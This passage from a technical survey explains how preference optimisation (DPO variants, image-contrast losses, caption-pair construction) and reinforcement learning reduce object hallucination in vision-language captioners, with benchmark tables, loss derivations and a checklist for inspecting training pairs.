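5. **Train.** Run DPO on low-rank adapters of rank 128, with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶.
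6. **Select.** Keep the version of the captioner with the lowest CHAIR-i on 500 held-out examples.

CHAIR-i doesn't measure coverage, so caption B of the invented photo would beat A, as C does, even though B names only two objects. B and C would tie.

The tie rule removed nearly 90 percent of the data, leaving 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5 and 77,000 for LLaVA-MORE. Many prompts are short questions, such as which sport a picture shows, and two short answers may well both contain no wrong objects. Keeping the ties and labelling them at random did surprisingly little damage. At β = 0.2, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-s on COCO was 14.0 percent with ties and 14.4 percent without, although the share of AMBER captions with an absent object was higher with ties (17.2 percent) than without (14.7 percent). The clearest benefit of the rule is a much shorter training run.

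Compagnoni and colleagues trained on 16 A100 processors, with batch sizes of 64 for LLaVA-1.5 and 16 for LLaVA-MORE. They tried three values of β and tested the models on AMBER, 500 COCO images and Object HalBench. All scores are percentages, and lower is better.

| Captioner | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Hal | COCO CHAIR-s | COCO CHAIR-i | Object HalBench CHAIR-s | Object HalBench CHAIR-i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
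| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.6 | 35.0 | 50.6 | 13.9 | 47.4 | 25.6 |
| β = 0.5 | 3.8 | 18.4 | 20.8 | 5.8 | 20.1 | 10.9 |
| β = 0.3 | 3.2 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 4.4 | 13.1 | 6.7 |
| β = 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 3.6 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 8.1 | 38.4 | 51.2 | 14.4 | 50.5 | 24.7 |
| β = 0.5 | 3.4 | 17.1 | 21.0 | 5.2 | 19.7 | 10.0 |
| β = 0.3 | 2.9 | 14.7 | 16.0 | 3.8 | 12.3 | 6.2 |
| β = 0.2 | 2.6 | 14.2 | 11.8 | 3.1 | 9.2 | 4.5 |

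These improvements are large and well outside the margin of error on every benchmark. On COCO, they are also much larger than those from HALVA or from training LLaVA-1.5 to stop earlier. As expected from the derivation, a lower β changes the captioner more, and coverage also ends up below the original model's. The differences between neighbouring values of β are mostly too small for these tests to confirm individually, but nearly all are in the same direction.

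The AMBER results are stronger evidence because that benchmark is not limited to the 80 categories used in the training signal. On general question-answering tests, LLaVA-1.5 stayed close to its original scores. LLaVA-MORE's scores fell somewhat more at β = 0.2, from 76.3 to 74.2 percent on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and from 61.8 to 59.0 percent on AI2D, which tests diagram reading.

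### Learning from the text alone

Compagnoni and colleagues print the captions that a captioner gave twelve images before and after training. For seven of the images, the original caption adds people who aren't there, often one on the left and one on the right, and the new caption leaves them out. The captioner may have become better at checking whether people are there. It may also have learned a habit of wording, not adding bystanders after it describes the main subject.

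DPO does not distinguish between these explanations. Suppose training makes C more likely and A less likely by the same factors whatever the image shows. The ratios are then +2 and −3 with the right image, a wrong image or no image, and the loss is 0.474 in each case. Both captions in a pair come with the same image, so the loss does not measure whether the preference depends on it.

Wang and colleagues tested this by training Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. On MMHalBench, a set of 96 questions whose answers GPT-4 rates from 0 to 6, the model trained without images did as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

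The result is striking but less conclusive than it sounds. Training with the images had raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so the version without images had little improvement to match. The pairs also covered the general quality of answers, which a model can partly judge from the text alone. Still, the finding is consistent with IRIS, where a score that ignored the image picked first-round preference pairs about as well as one that used it.

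A captioner that learns not to mention bystanders can hallucinate less on typical photographs, because bystanders in generated captions are often invented. But it will leave out bystanders who are really there. The habit also does little to help when the prompt contains a false assumption. On MMHalBench's questions of that kind, Bunny's score rose from 0.83 to 1.50 after DPO, still far below the maximum of 6.

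### Contrasting images as well as captions

The remedy in mDPO is to add pairs in which the caption stays the same and the image changes. Let r_w′ be the log-probability ratio of the chosen caption when the model receives a degraded copy of the image. The added loss is

L_image = −log σ(β(r_w − r_w′)).

If training raises the caption's probability equally for both images, this loss stays at 0.693. If the log-ratio is +2 with the real photo and −1 with the degraded one, the loss falls to 0.554. The full objective is the sum of L_DPO, L_image and the anchor.

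On Object HalBench, ordinary DPO left Bunny's CHAIR-s almost unchanged (43.0 percent before and 44.3 after), while mDPO lowered it to 27.0. Most of the gain came from the image pairs. Adding only the image pairs to DPO gave 34.3 percent, and adding only the anchor gave 40.3. With 300 test items, the anchor's contribution is within the margin of error, whether it is added to DPO alone or to DPO with image pairs. On the questions with false assumptions, the score rose to 4.17.

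Of the degraded images tested, a random crop of the original worked best. An unrelated image left CHAIR-s at 40.7 percent, presumably because the model can distinguish it from the original without attending to any detail. The weakness of a random crop is that it may leave the objects in the caption untouched or remove all of them.

*LPOI* (Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim, 2025) hides a particular object instead. Grounding-DINO finds an object in the image, preferably one from the first sentence of the chosen answer. Software then covers the object's bounding box in stages, for instance 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, and draws a red circle to direct the model's attention there. A vision-language model checks that fully covering the object leads to a wrong answer. If it does not, the software tries another object.

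Training then teaches the captioner to rank the images by how much of the object is visible. Let S₁, S₂ and S₃ be β times the log-probability ratio of the chosen answer for three images, from uncovered to fully covered. The ranking loss is

L_rank = −log [e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₂ + e^S₃)] − log [e^S₂ / (e^S₂ + e^S₃)].

The loss starts at 1.79, when all three values are 0, and falls to 1.51 when they are 0.2, 0 and −0.2. LPOI adds this loss to DPO and the anchor. The extra images slow each training step, so Pesaran zadeh and colleagues also compared the methods after equal training time, 20 hours on one processor. LPOI still had the lowest CHAIR-s on Object HalBench, but the differences were too small to rank the methods. They ran this test on Idefics2-8B, whose original rate was only 6.3 percent.

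In *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment*, Kim and Yoon (2026) use two real images that differ in a detail, such as a butterfly facing left and one facing right. They searched about 17 million images for pairs that CLIP represents as nearly identical but DINOv2, an image model trained without text, represents as different. GPT-4o then wrote a prompt and a matching answer for each image. This produced about 5,000 contrasting pairs.

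JoMPO applies DPO in both directions, so "facing left" is the chosen answer for one image and the rejected answer for the other. The model therefore can't reduce the total loss by learning a preference that ignores the image. If training favours "left" by the same margin m for both images, the two DPO losses add up to −log σ(m) − log σ(−m), which is smallest at m = 0. JoMPO also includes a ranking loss, which trains the model to give each answer the highest probability with its own image, a lower one with no image, and the lowest with the other image.

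The table compares these methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using CHAIR-s scores on Object HalBench, in percent. Each row comes from a different experiment with its own training data.

| Experiment | Original | DPO | With cropped images | With the new image contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 54.7 | 49.0 | 35.7 | – |
| Pesaran zadeh and colleagues | 49.7 | 42.3 | 30.7 | 24.3 |
| Kim and Yoon | 55.7 | 28.3 | 26.0 | 12.3 |

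Image contrasts beat ordinary DPO in every row, but by varying amounts. LPOI's advantage over cropping is within the margin of error here, though it was larger on LLaVA-1.5-13B (24.3 against 33.3 percent). In Kim and Yoon's experiment, cropping barely helped because DPO alone had already halved the rate. Their pairs differ in a visible detail, so a model may learn more from them even with ordinary DPO.

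JoMPO's advantage is less consistent elsewhere. With the 13B model on AMBER, 24.1 percent of JoMPO's captions contained an absent object, compared with 23.4 percent for the cropping method. The 7B model's ScienceQA score also fell from 68.5 to 63.7 percent, while its scores rose on several tests that depend more on the image.

CHAIR-DPO complicates the case for image contrasts because it uses ordinary DPO and still reached 8.6 percent on the same benchmark, lower than any figure in the table. The comparison is not fair, since CHAIR-DPO had at least seven times as many pairs as these experiments and chose them with a version of the measure that the benchmark reports. But the result does show that ordinary DPO can reach a very low CHAIR score without image contrasts. Whether adding them would make CHAIR-DPO's captions more accurate is still unknown, and would be worth testing on images that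 really do contain the objects usually found in such scenes.

### Preferences that ignore helpful context

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, looked for a similar problem with a different kind of input. Some recent training sets give the model a correct text description of part of the scene along with the image and the prompt. Ko and colleagues asked whether this description strengthens the model's preference for the better response. Their measure, contextual preference gain, is

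gain = margin with the description − margin without it.

After Qwen2-VL-2B was trained with DPO or either of two DPO variants, the gain measured on 2,000 training examples was close to zero. Across several models, a higher gain went with a lower hallucination rate, but this correlation does not show that raising the gain reduces hallucination.

Their method, C²-DPO, raises the gain directly by adding two terms to the DPO loss: −log σ(gain) and a second DPO loss on the input without the description. Without the second loss, the gain could grow just because the model's preference got worse when the description was missing. The table gives the percentage of responses with a hallucinated object on Object HalBench.

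| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 16.1 |
| DPO without descriptions | 27.4 | 6.0 |
| DPO with descriptions | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| C²-DPO | 4.8 | 1.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from including the descriptions. The new loss accounts for about one percentage point, or roughly three responses out of 300, which is too few to establish a real difference. The paper reports that C²-DPO gave a 60 percent reduction on Qwen2-VL in the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated, but the drop in its figures, from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, is a 37.5 percent reduction. Using only one of the two added terms gave no clear improvement on either model, and it made the response rate worse on Qwen2-VL.

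On AMBER, the share of Qwen2-VL's captions with a hallucination was 17.5 percent after DPO with descriptions and 16.1 percent after C²-DPO. Ko and colleagues also tried removing the image instead of the description when computing the gain, which is closer to the test in mDPO. That version did as well on Object HalBench but scored 18.2 percent on AMBER, slightly worse than DPO with descriptions. They suggest keeping the image as the main evidence, because without it the responses can be checked only against the description. Together with the mixed results for cropped images, this result suggests that an image contrast helps most when the two images differ in the detail that the caption gets right or wrong.

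## Choosing where the caption pairs come from

Ideally, the two captions in a preference pair differ only in whether their details are true. Real pairs also differ in length, style and how likely the captioner is to write them. Yu and colleagues divide the difference into the behaviour that makes one caption better, shallow features that merely accompany it, and random variation in wording. DPO trains on all three, so how the developer makes the pairs affects how much the captioner learns about images.

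### Correcting the captioner's own captions

For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues had people correct responses instead of ranking them. Annotators often disagreed about which of two long responses was better when each had its own mistakes, and a ranking doesn't provide the right answer. So the annotators replaced the false segments in about 1,400 responses from the model Muffin. Each original became the rejected response, and its edited version became the chosen one. The edited responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. About 41 percent of the corrections concerned objects, 20 percent positions and 16.5 percent numbers.

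Most words are the same in both versions, so Yu and colleagues gave the corrected ones more weight. In the DPO loss, they replaced a response's log-probability with

(1/N) × [sum of log p over unchanged tokens + γ × sum of log p over corrected tokens],

where γ is greater than 1 and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. If a response has 70 unchanged tokens and 10 corrected ones, the corrected tokens have 12.5 percent of the weight at γ = 1 and 42 percent at γ = 5.

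Training lowered the share of Muffin's responses that mentioned an absent object from 50.5 to 12.2 percent on Object HalBench, and the share with any hallucination from 74.7 to 55.5 percent in the human check. Only part of this improvement came from the pairs. Yu and colleagues also trained the model on human-written answers to questions about images, and stopped randomly cropping training images, because a crop can remove an object that the text mentions. They found that both changes helped.

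A model can make the corrections instead. HA-DPO, the method in *Beyond Hallucinations* (2023), uses about 6,000 pairs with feedback from GPT-4. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025), Yang, Luo and colleagues class it with methods that correct a model's own responses, but Ye and colleagues group it with methods that inject errors. HA-DPO's pairs are meant to have a consistent style. If GPT-4 wrote all the chosen captions and the captioner wrote all the rejected ones, the captioner could lower its loss just by imitating GPT-4's phrasing.

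### Writing errors into a good caption

*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduces POVID, which starts from a good caption and makes a worse one. It takes 17,000 examples from LLaVA's training data and uses the existing answers as the chosen responses. To create the rejected responses, GPT-4V adds plausible errors to those answers, including wrong attributes, wrong relations and absent objects that often appear in similar scenes. In one example, it added fishing poles to a description of two men in a small boat.

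As with HALVA, the added errors may not be the ones the captioner makes. POVID therefore has a second stage, which adds noise to the image so that the captioner relies more on learned word patterns. At each position in the chosen answer, the captioner receives the noisy image and the correct words so far, and its most probable next token is added to a second rejected answer. For example, after "there are knife and", the captioner may predict "fork" although the picture shows a plate.

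LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-s fell from 66.8 to 39.6 percent with GPT-4V's errors alone, to 50.4 percent with the noisy images alone, and to 31.8 percent with both. But when Yang and colleagues tested the released POVID model on Object HalBench, they found a much smaller drop, from 55.7 to 50.7 percent.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, developed APASI, which needs neither GPT-4V nor reference captions. The chosen caption is the captioner's own, including any errors. The rejected caption is a copy with some invented sentences:

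1. **Count.** Software counts how often objects appear together across all of the captioner's captions.
2. **Select sentences.** It picks a fifth of the caption's sentences to replace, favouring later ones. In a caption with L sentences, sentence k has weight 1 + (k − 1)/L.
3. **Select objects.** For each of these sentences, it picks an object that often appears with the others but that the caption doesn't mention.
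4. **Invent.** The captioner receives the preceding text without the image and completes a sentence that begins by asserting the object's presence.

CHAIR-s fell from 51.0 to 38.1 percent with 23,000 images. Three rounds of training, with new captions and fewer replaced sentences each time, lowered it to 31.7 percent, and one round with 130,000 images lowered it to 23.2 percent.

An error in the chosen caption has no effect on the loss if it comes before the point where the two captions first differ. The tokens up to that point have the same probabilities in both captions, so their contributions to r_w − r_l cancel. But if the chosen caption invents a chair in a sentence that APASI replaces, only the chosen caption mentions the chair, and training makes that mention more likely. APASI also doesn't check that the object it injects is absent from the image. If a kitchen caption leaves out a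 table that is really there, the injected sentence about a table may be true, and training then discourages a correct statement.

### Ranking several samples

The captioner can also write several captions, and a better one is then paired with a worse one. In RLAIF-V, a stronger open model checks the claims in each response, and the response with fewer errors is chosen. *RLAIF-V* (2024) reports that this lowered LLaVA-1.5's rate of object hallucination on Object HalBench by 80.7 percent.

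CSR, from *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (2024), builds candidate responses one sentence at a time. The captioner scores each of its own sentences, and CSR adjusts the score by how relevant the sentence is to the image. CSR uses these scores to choose which candidates to continue. It then pairs the finished responses with the highest and lowest total scores, and alternates between making pairs and training on them.

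Both captions in such a pair come from the captioner, so they have similar styles. But as in IRIS, the pair does little to correct a hallucination that both captions contain.

Ranking by the number of errors also favours short captions. If one caption makes 10 claims, another makes 20, and each claim has an independent 15 percent chance of being false, the shorter caption has fewer errors 69 percent of the time and the longer one only 15 percent, although they are equally accurate on average. Ranking by the share of false claims almost removes this bias, with the shorter caption ranking higher 45 percent of the time and the longer one 41 percent, but it still does not reward the longer caption for describing more.

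### Pairs that differ in one sentence

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, make pairs that share the same opening and differ only in the next sentence. Their method, SENTINEL, repeats five steps until the caption is complete:

1. The captioner writes several versions of the next sentence.
2. A parser extracts the objects from each version.
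3. Two open-vocabulary detectors, Grounding-DINO and YOLO-World, search the image for each object. An object counts as real if both find it and as hallucinated if neither does. The method ignores objects on which they disagree.
4. A version with a hallucinated object becomes the rejected sentence, and a version with only real objects becomes the chosen one. The chosen sentence must also mention something from the text so far, because training on unrelated sentences gave worse results.
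5. The chosen sentence joins the opening for the next round.

DPO then compares the two sentences, given the image and the shared opening. This targets the first hallucination in a caption, before it can lead to others. When Peng and colleagues removed hallucinated objects from the second sentence of captions in a preliminary experiment, later sentences also contained fewer hallucinated objects.

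SENTINEL reports about 92 percent less hallucination on Object HalBench and 65 percent less on AMBER. When Khayatan and colleagues tested the released models on COCO images, training had lowered CHAIR-s from 53.0 to 9.0 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The newer models improved far less, from 37.8 to 36.6 percent for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 28.6 to 23.6 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. SENTINEL's labels cover only whether objects are present, so they don't directly teach the captioner to correct a wrong colour or count.

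### Captions the model would almost never write

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO works best on-policy, with captions the reference model could plausibly have written. A corrected caption may be accurate but very unlike anything the model would write. They call such a caption off-policy and argue that DPO can hardly learn from it.

Their argument starts from the KL penalty, under which the best policy only rescales the reference model's probabilities. A caption that starts at zero probability therefore stays there, however good it is. Real captioners don't give any caption a probability of exactly zero, but the problem remains in a weaker form. Suppose an editor rewrites a 100-token caption in an unfamiliar style, and each token is 0.55 times as likely as in the captioner's own version. The whole caption is then about 10²⁶ times less likely. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 makes up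 for a factor of only 22,000.

DPO's updates may also shrink too early. If a chosen caption's probability rises from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻¹⁵, its log ratio is 34.5. With β = 0.1 and no change in the rejected caption's probability, the margin is 3.45, and the factor that scales the pair's gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.03. The pair then has little effect on training, although the captioner is still very unlikely to write the chosen caption.

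This argument applies best to captions that someone has rewritten throughout. If the only correction is from "red" to "blue", the captioning model may already have assigned "blue" a fairly high probability, and the rest of the caption is still in the model's own style.

Yang and colleagues' method, OPA-DPO, first makes the corrections more likely and then runs DPO:

1. **Generate.** LLaVA-1.5 answers 4,800 prompts from RLAIF-V's data.
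2. **Correct.** GPT-4V compares each answer with the image and a reference answer, rates the severity of the hallucination in each sentence, and changes as little as possible to fix the errors.
3. **Align.** Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected and reference answers makes them more probable.
4. **Train on pairs.** The resulting model is both the starting point and the reference model for DPO. The corrected and reference answers are the chosen responses, and the captioner's original answers are the rejected ones. Training also includes an image contrast and an anchor like those in mDPO.

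They tested the steps separately on LLaVA-1.5-7B. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Object HalBench CHAIR-s | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 34.7 | 51.6 |
| Supervised step only | 28.0 | 23.2 | 52.8 |
| DPO only | 23.0 | 22.6 | 48.0 |
| Both | 13.0 | 11.6 | 47.9 |

The full method roughly halved hallucination rates compared with DPO alone, with almost no further loss of coverage. On the 13B model, CHAIR-s was 32.7 percent with DPO alone and 16.3 percent with both steps. Yang and colleagues also measured the probabilities each model assigned to 200 heavily revised answers. DPO alone barely changed these probabilities, while the full method clearly raised them.

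These results support adding the supervised step, but they don't show that the captioner learns little from off-policy pairs. DPO alone more than halved CHAIR-s. It may have done so mainly by making the captioner's own errors less likely, which doesn't require learning to write the corrections. The full method also trains for longer than DPO alone, and Yang and colleagues don't report a DPO run with the same total training. The supervised step accounts for much of the gain and, unlike DPO, did not reduce coverage.

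An experiment by Xu, Zhu and colleagues in *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models* is harder to reconcile with the strong form of the argument. They had GPT-4V make minimal corrections to LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions and trained the captioner on 5,000 of the resulting pairs with ordinary DPO. CHAIR-s fell from 47.3 to 6.1 percent without a supervised step. They don't report coverage, so some of the drop may come from less detailed captions. Still, DPO can evidently benefit from corrected captions when the corrections are small.

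### Five kinds of feedback on one captioner

Ye and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5-7B models trained on five kinds of feedback, including their own FeedQuill. DeCapBench measures both accuracy and completeness, and higher scores are better.

| Feedback | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | DeCapBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| HA-DPO | 49.3 | 25.5 | 22.5 |
| POVID | 31.8 | 5.4 | 23.5 |
| CSR | 15.7 | 7.9 | 23.7 |
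| RLAIF-V | 8.5 | 4.3 | 28.2 |
| FeedQuill | 5.1 | 2.6 | 34.5 |

Ranking the captioner's own samples did better than correcting captions or injecting errors. CHAIR-s scores range from 5.1 percent to slightly worse than the original model's, although the small increase with HA-DPO is within the margin of error. The DeCapBench score fell with HA-DPO, POVID and CSR.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The POVID scores exactly match those that Zhou and colleagues published, but in their test the original model scored 66.8 and 12.7 percent, compared with 47.8 and 25.3 percent here. If Ye and colleagues copied the POVID scores, that row is not comparable with the others. The datasets also differ in size and images. FeedQuill uses reinforcement learning with reward models instead of DPO, so its lead may not come from its feedback alone.

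In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues tested what a model learns from each set of pairs. They trained a separate reward model, which scores responses, on each set and measured how often it preferred the chosen response in held-out pairs from every set. Each row below is a training set and each column is a test set. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Trained on | HA-DPO | RLHF-V | POVID | CSR | RLAIF-V |
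|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HA-DPO | 93.5 | 81.1 | 23.7 | 53.5 | 51.0 |
| RLHF-V | 82.0 | 94.7 | 30.7 | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| POVID | 32.5 | 30.6 | 99.5 | 59.4 | 52.5 |
| CSR | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.3 | 87.5 | 51.8 |
| RLAIF-V | 69.5 | 49.5 | 77.6 | 55.5 | 68.1 |

The reward model trained on POVID was almost perfect on POVID's pairs but far worse than chance on HA-DPO and RLHF-V. A model that had learned to recognise hallucinations should beat chance on all three, so this one probably learned to recognise edited text instead. The edited response is the worse one in POVID but the better one in RLHF-V, so a model that learned to reject edited text on POVID would choose the wrong response on RLHF-V. The similar result on HA-DPO fits Yang and colleagues' description of it as a method of correction.

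RLAIF-V's pairs contain no edited responses, and even the reward model trained on them got only 68 percent right. This may be because the pairs offer fewer shortcuts or because more of their labels are wrong. Either way, very high accuracy on held-out pairs from the same set is not evidence that a model learns anything about images from the pairs.

### Length as a shortcut

Khayatan and colleagues found a large length bias in one of the three ways they made caption pairs for HalluVL-DPO. All three use the captioner itself:

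- **One-sided hint:** a hint about which objects are present or absent goes into the prompt for only one of the two captions. A true hint helps to produce a chosen caption, and a false one a rejected caption.
- **Contrasting hints:** both prompts contain a hint, one true and the other false.
- **Injected sentence:** the captioner writes a full caption. Software replaces one sentence, usually a late one, with a statement that an absent object is present, and the captioner continues from there.

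They report these average lengths, in tokens, for Qwen2-VL-7B:

| Strategy | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided hint | 95 | 185 |
| Contrasting hints | 106 | 103 |
| Injected sentence | 173 | 172 |

After training only on the one-sided pairs, the captioner wrote captions that were over 70 percent shorter. The example caption in Khayatan and colleagues' paper has no hallucinations but leaves out much of the scene. The other two strategies also reduced hallucination and kept captions much closer to the original length.

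DPO can reduce its loss through the difference in caption length alone. If training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a chosen caption of 95 tokens has a log ratio of −0.95, and a rejected one of 185 tokens has −1.85. At β = 0.1, the margin is 0.09 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.649, although the model has learned nothing about the image. With captions of equal length, the same change would leave the loss at 0.693. Training on these pairs also teaches the captioner directly to stop earlier, because the chosen captions are shorter.

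Dividing each log ratio by the caption's length would remove the effect in this calculation, but the chosen captions would still end earlier. Matching the lengths when making the pairs is better. Khayatan and colleagues' final training set includes caption pairs from all three strategies.

### Giving some pairs more weight

Xu and colleagues' method, HD-DPO, gives severe hallucinations more weight, whereas ordinary DPO ignores severity. To select images likely to cause errors, they add noise to each one and measure how much the captioner's description deteriorates. They then use GPT-4V to correct the captions and label the types of error in each sentence.

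The severity of a sentence is the product of two numbers. One depends on whether the captioner can recognise its own mistake. It is 0.5 if the captioner recognises the error when asked, 1 if it does so only after reading GPT-4V's explanation, and 1.5 if it still doesn't. The other is 1 for one type of error plus 0.5 for each further type, multiplied by 1.2 if an object is wrong. A sentence with a wrong count and a wrong position that the captioner never recognises therefore scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The pair's weight s is the average over its false sentences, with longer sentences counting more. The loss is

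−log σ(βr_w − sβr_l).

A weight s above 1 pushes down the rejected caption's likelihood more strongly, but it can also make likelihood displacement worse. If both captions have a log ratio of −5 and β = 0.1, the margin is 0 in ordinary DPO but 0.25 with s = 1.5. The loss therefore falls even though the chosen caption has become less likely by the same factor as the rejected one. An anchor on the chosen caption would counter this.

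The weighting added little. CHAIR-s was 6.1 percent with ordinary DPO on random images, 5.6 with selected images, 4.5 with the weighted loss, and 4.1 when the method also emphasised the relevant image regions. Ordinary DPO accounts for about 95 percent of the drop from 47.3 to 4.1 percent, and the remaining 2-point gain would be within the margin of error for separate samples of 500 images.

Xu and colleagues also trained separate models on 1,000 examples of each error type. Training on object errors lowered CHAIR-s to 36.7 percent, and training on attribute errors lowered it to 37.7 percent, even though CHAIR doesn't measure attributes. The model trained on attribute errors may have learned to describe images more accurately in general, or just to include less in its captions.

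Khayatan and colleagues weight pairs by how much their meanings differ, on a scale from 1 to 3. A pair gets the top weight if one response mentions an object that the other doesn't. Weighting lowered CHAIR-s from 23.4 to 19.4 percent on Qwen2-VL-7B but raised it from 12.0 to 14.8 percent on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Both differences are within the margin for separate samples, so these results don't clearly support this kind of weighting either.

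### Checking pairs with judges

A judge can also check whether the chosen response in each pair is better. *Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) did this for 8,386 existing pairs, using Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini as judges. The judges had to reject a pair if the chosen response was still unsupported by the image, lost essential correct content or was not clearly better. A pair passed if either judge approved it. Otherwise, LLaVA-1.5-7B rewrote the chosen response and GPT-4.1-mini checked the result.

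When the prompt contained only instructions, the judges rejected 568 pairs, or 7 percent. When Alqahtani and colleagues added two worked examples, the judges rejected more than twice as many: 1,254 pairs, or 15 percent. After repairs, the final sets had 8,062 and 7,874 pairs, respectively. Nobody checked the judges' decisions by hand, so it is unclear which prompt led to more accurate ones.

Accepting a pair on a single approval is lenient. If each of the two judges wrongly approves 30 percent of bad pairs, and their mistakes are independent, then 51 percent of bad pairs pass when one approval is enough, compared with 9 percent when both judges must approve. The stricter rule would also discard more good pairs, which matters less when pairs are plentiful.

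Alqahtani and colleagues combined the checked pairs with a loss that demands a larger margin for severe errors. With their settings, this extra margin is at most 0.05, which makes the initial push only 2.5 percent stronger. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on each set and obtained these percentages:

| Training | Object HalBench CHAIR-s | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 35.9 | 51.7 |
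| Ordinary DPO, all pairs | 37.7 | 25.2 | 49.9 |
| Checked pairs | 36.0 | 25.5 | 49.6 |
| Checked pairs, two examples in the prompt | 40.3 | 26.9 | 50.4 |

The best Object HalBench result beats ordinary DPO by 1.7 points, or five responses out of 300, which is too small a difference to show a benefit. The stricter check gave a slightly worse score. Checking may help more with a noisier dataset, since the judges here approved most pairs from the start.

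### How to inspect a pair set

Before training, a developer can check a set of pairs as follows:

- **Accuracy:** look at 100 random pairs with their images and count how often the chosen caption really has fewer errors. If the answer is 90, the margin of error is about 6 points.
- **Lost details:** in the same sample, count the true details that appear only in the rejected caption. Training may teach the captioner to leave these out.
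- **Length:** compare the average number of tokens and claims in chosen and rejected captions, and count how often the chosen one is shorter.
- **Text shortcuts:** train a small classifier to identify the chosen caption without the image. If it does almost as well as one that receives the image, the pairs probably differ in style or in typical objects.
- **Likelihood:** compute the reference model's average log-probability per token for both captions. If the chosen captions are much less likely, use smaller corrections or add a supervised step before DPO.
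- **Error types:** compare the errors in the rejected captions with those in a fresh sample of the captioner's output. A set with only invented objects is a poor match for a captioner that mostly gets colours wrong.
- **Overlap:** remove any images that also appear in the test set.
- **Trial run:** train on 1,000 pairs, then measure caption length and recall on held-out images before paying for the full run.

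## Rewarding captions against object lists and reference captions

In reinforcement learning, the captioner writes new captions throughout training, and software gives each one a reward. Training makes captions more likely if they score better than expected and less likely if they score worse. The rewards apply to the captioner's current output, while DPO usually works from a fixed set of pairs, whose labels describe errors that an earlier version made. The reward can be any number that software can compute from a finished caption, such as the F1 of the objects it names or its similarity to captions that people wrote.

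### What happened when researchers rewarded CIDEr

The usual reward for early captioners was CIDEr, which measures similarity to human-written captions. Researchers raised it with self-critical training, a simple reinforcement learning method. Rohrbach and colleagues (first five rows below) and Biten and colleagues (last two rows) compared captioners before and after this training. CIDEr is multiplied by 100, and CHAIR-s is in percent.

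| Captioner | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | CHAIR-s before | CHAIR-s after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8 | 12.2 |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4 | 13.6 |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3 | 10.4 |
| UpDown | 108.4 | 121.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| AoA | 111.0 | 127.2 | 9.1 | 9.6 |

CIDEr rose for all seven captioners, and hallucination rose for five of them. The changes in hallucination for FC and AoA are within the margin of error for separate samples of 5,000 images, but the other four increases are larger than that.

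Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr penalises hallucinated objects too little. Adding a plausible guess to a caption raises its score if the references mention the object, and lowers it only slightly if they don't. They also evaluated a captioner trained to write captions that a second network could not tell from human ones. Its CHAIR-s fell from 10.7 to 8.2 percent, while its CIDEr dropped from 100.4 to 79.3. So the problem seems to have been using CIDEr as the target, rather than training on something other than the next word.

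When Biten and colleagues also gave the captioner a list of the objects in the image, CIDEr training no longer increased UpDown's CHAIR-s. UpDown's score went from 6.4 to 5.9 percent and AoA's from 7.1 to 7.8 percent, with both changes within the margin of error.

### PPO

A reward means little on its own. If an image is so simple that most captions score about 0.9, a caption with a reward of 0.85 is below average for that image. Reinforcement learning methods therefore use the advantage, which is the reward minus the expected reward.

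Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a widely used method of this kind, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed and tested on simulated robots and video games. For captioning, each round has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The current captioner, π_old, writes captions for a batch of images, and software computes their rewards.
2. **Estimate.** A second network, the value model, predicts the final reward from the image and the text so far. Comparing the actual reward with these predictions gives an advantage A for each token.
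3. **Update.** Let ρ be the token's probability under the captioner being trained, divided by its probability under π_old. Training maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A), where "clip" limits ρ to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.
4. **Repeat.** After several updates on the same captions, the captioner writes new ones.

With ε = 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to make a token with a positive advantage more likely once it is 1.2 times as likely as when the captioner wrote it, or to make one with a negative advantage less likely once it is 0.8 times as likely. Without this limit, repeated updates on the same samples can make the policy much worse. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the best result, Schulman and colleagues got an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

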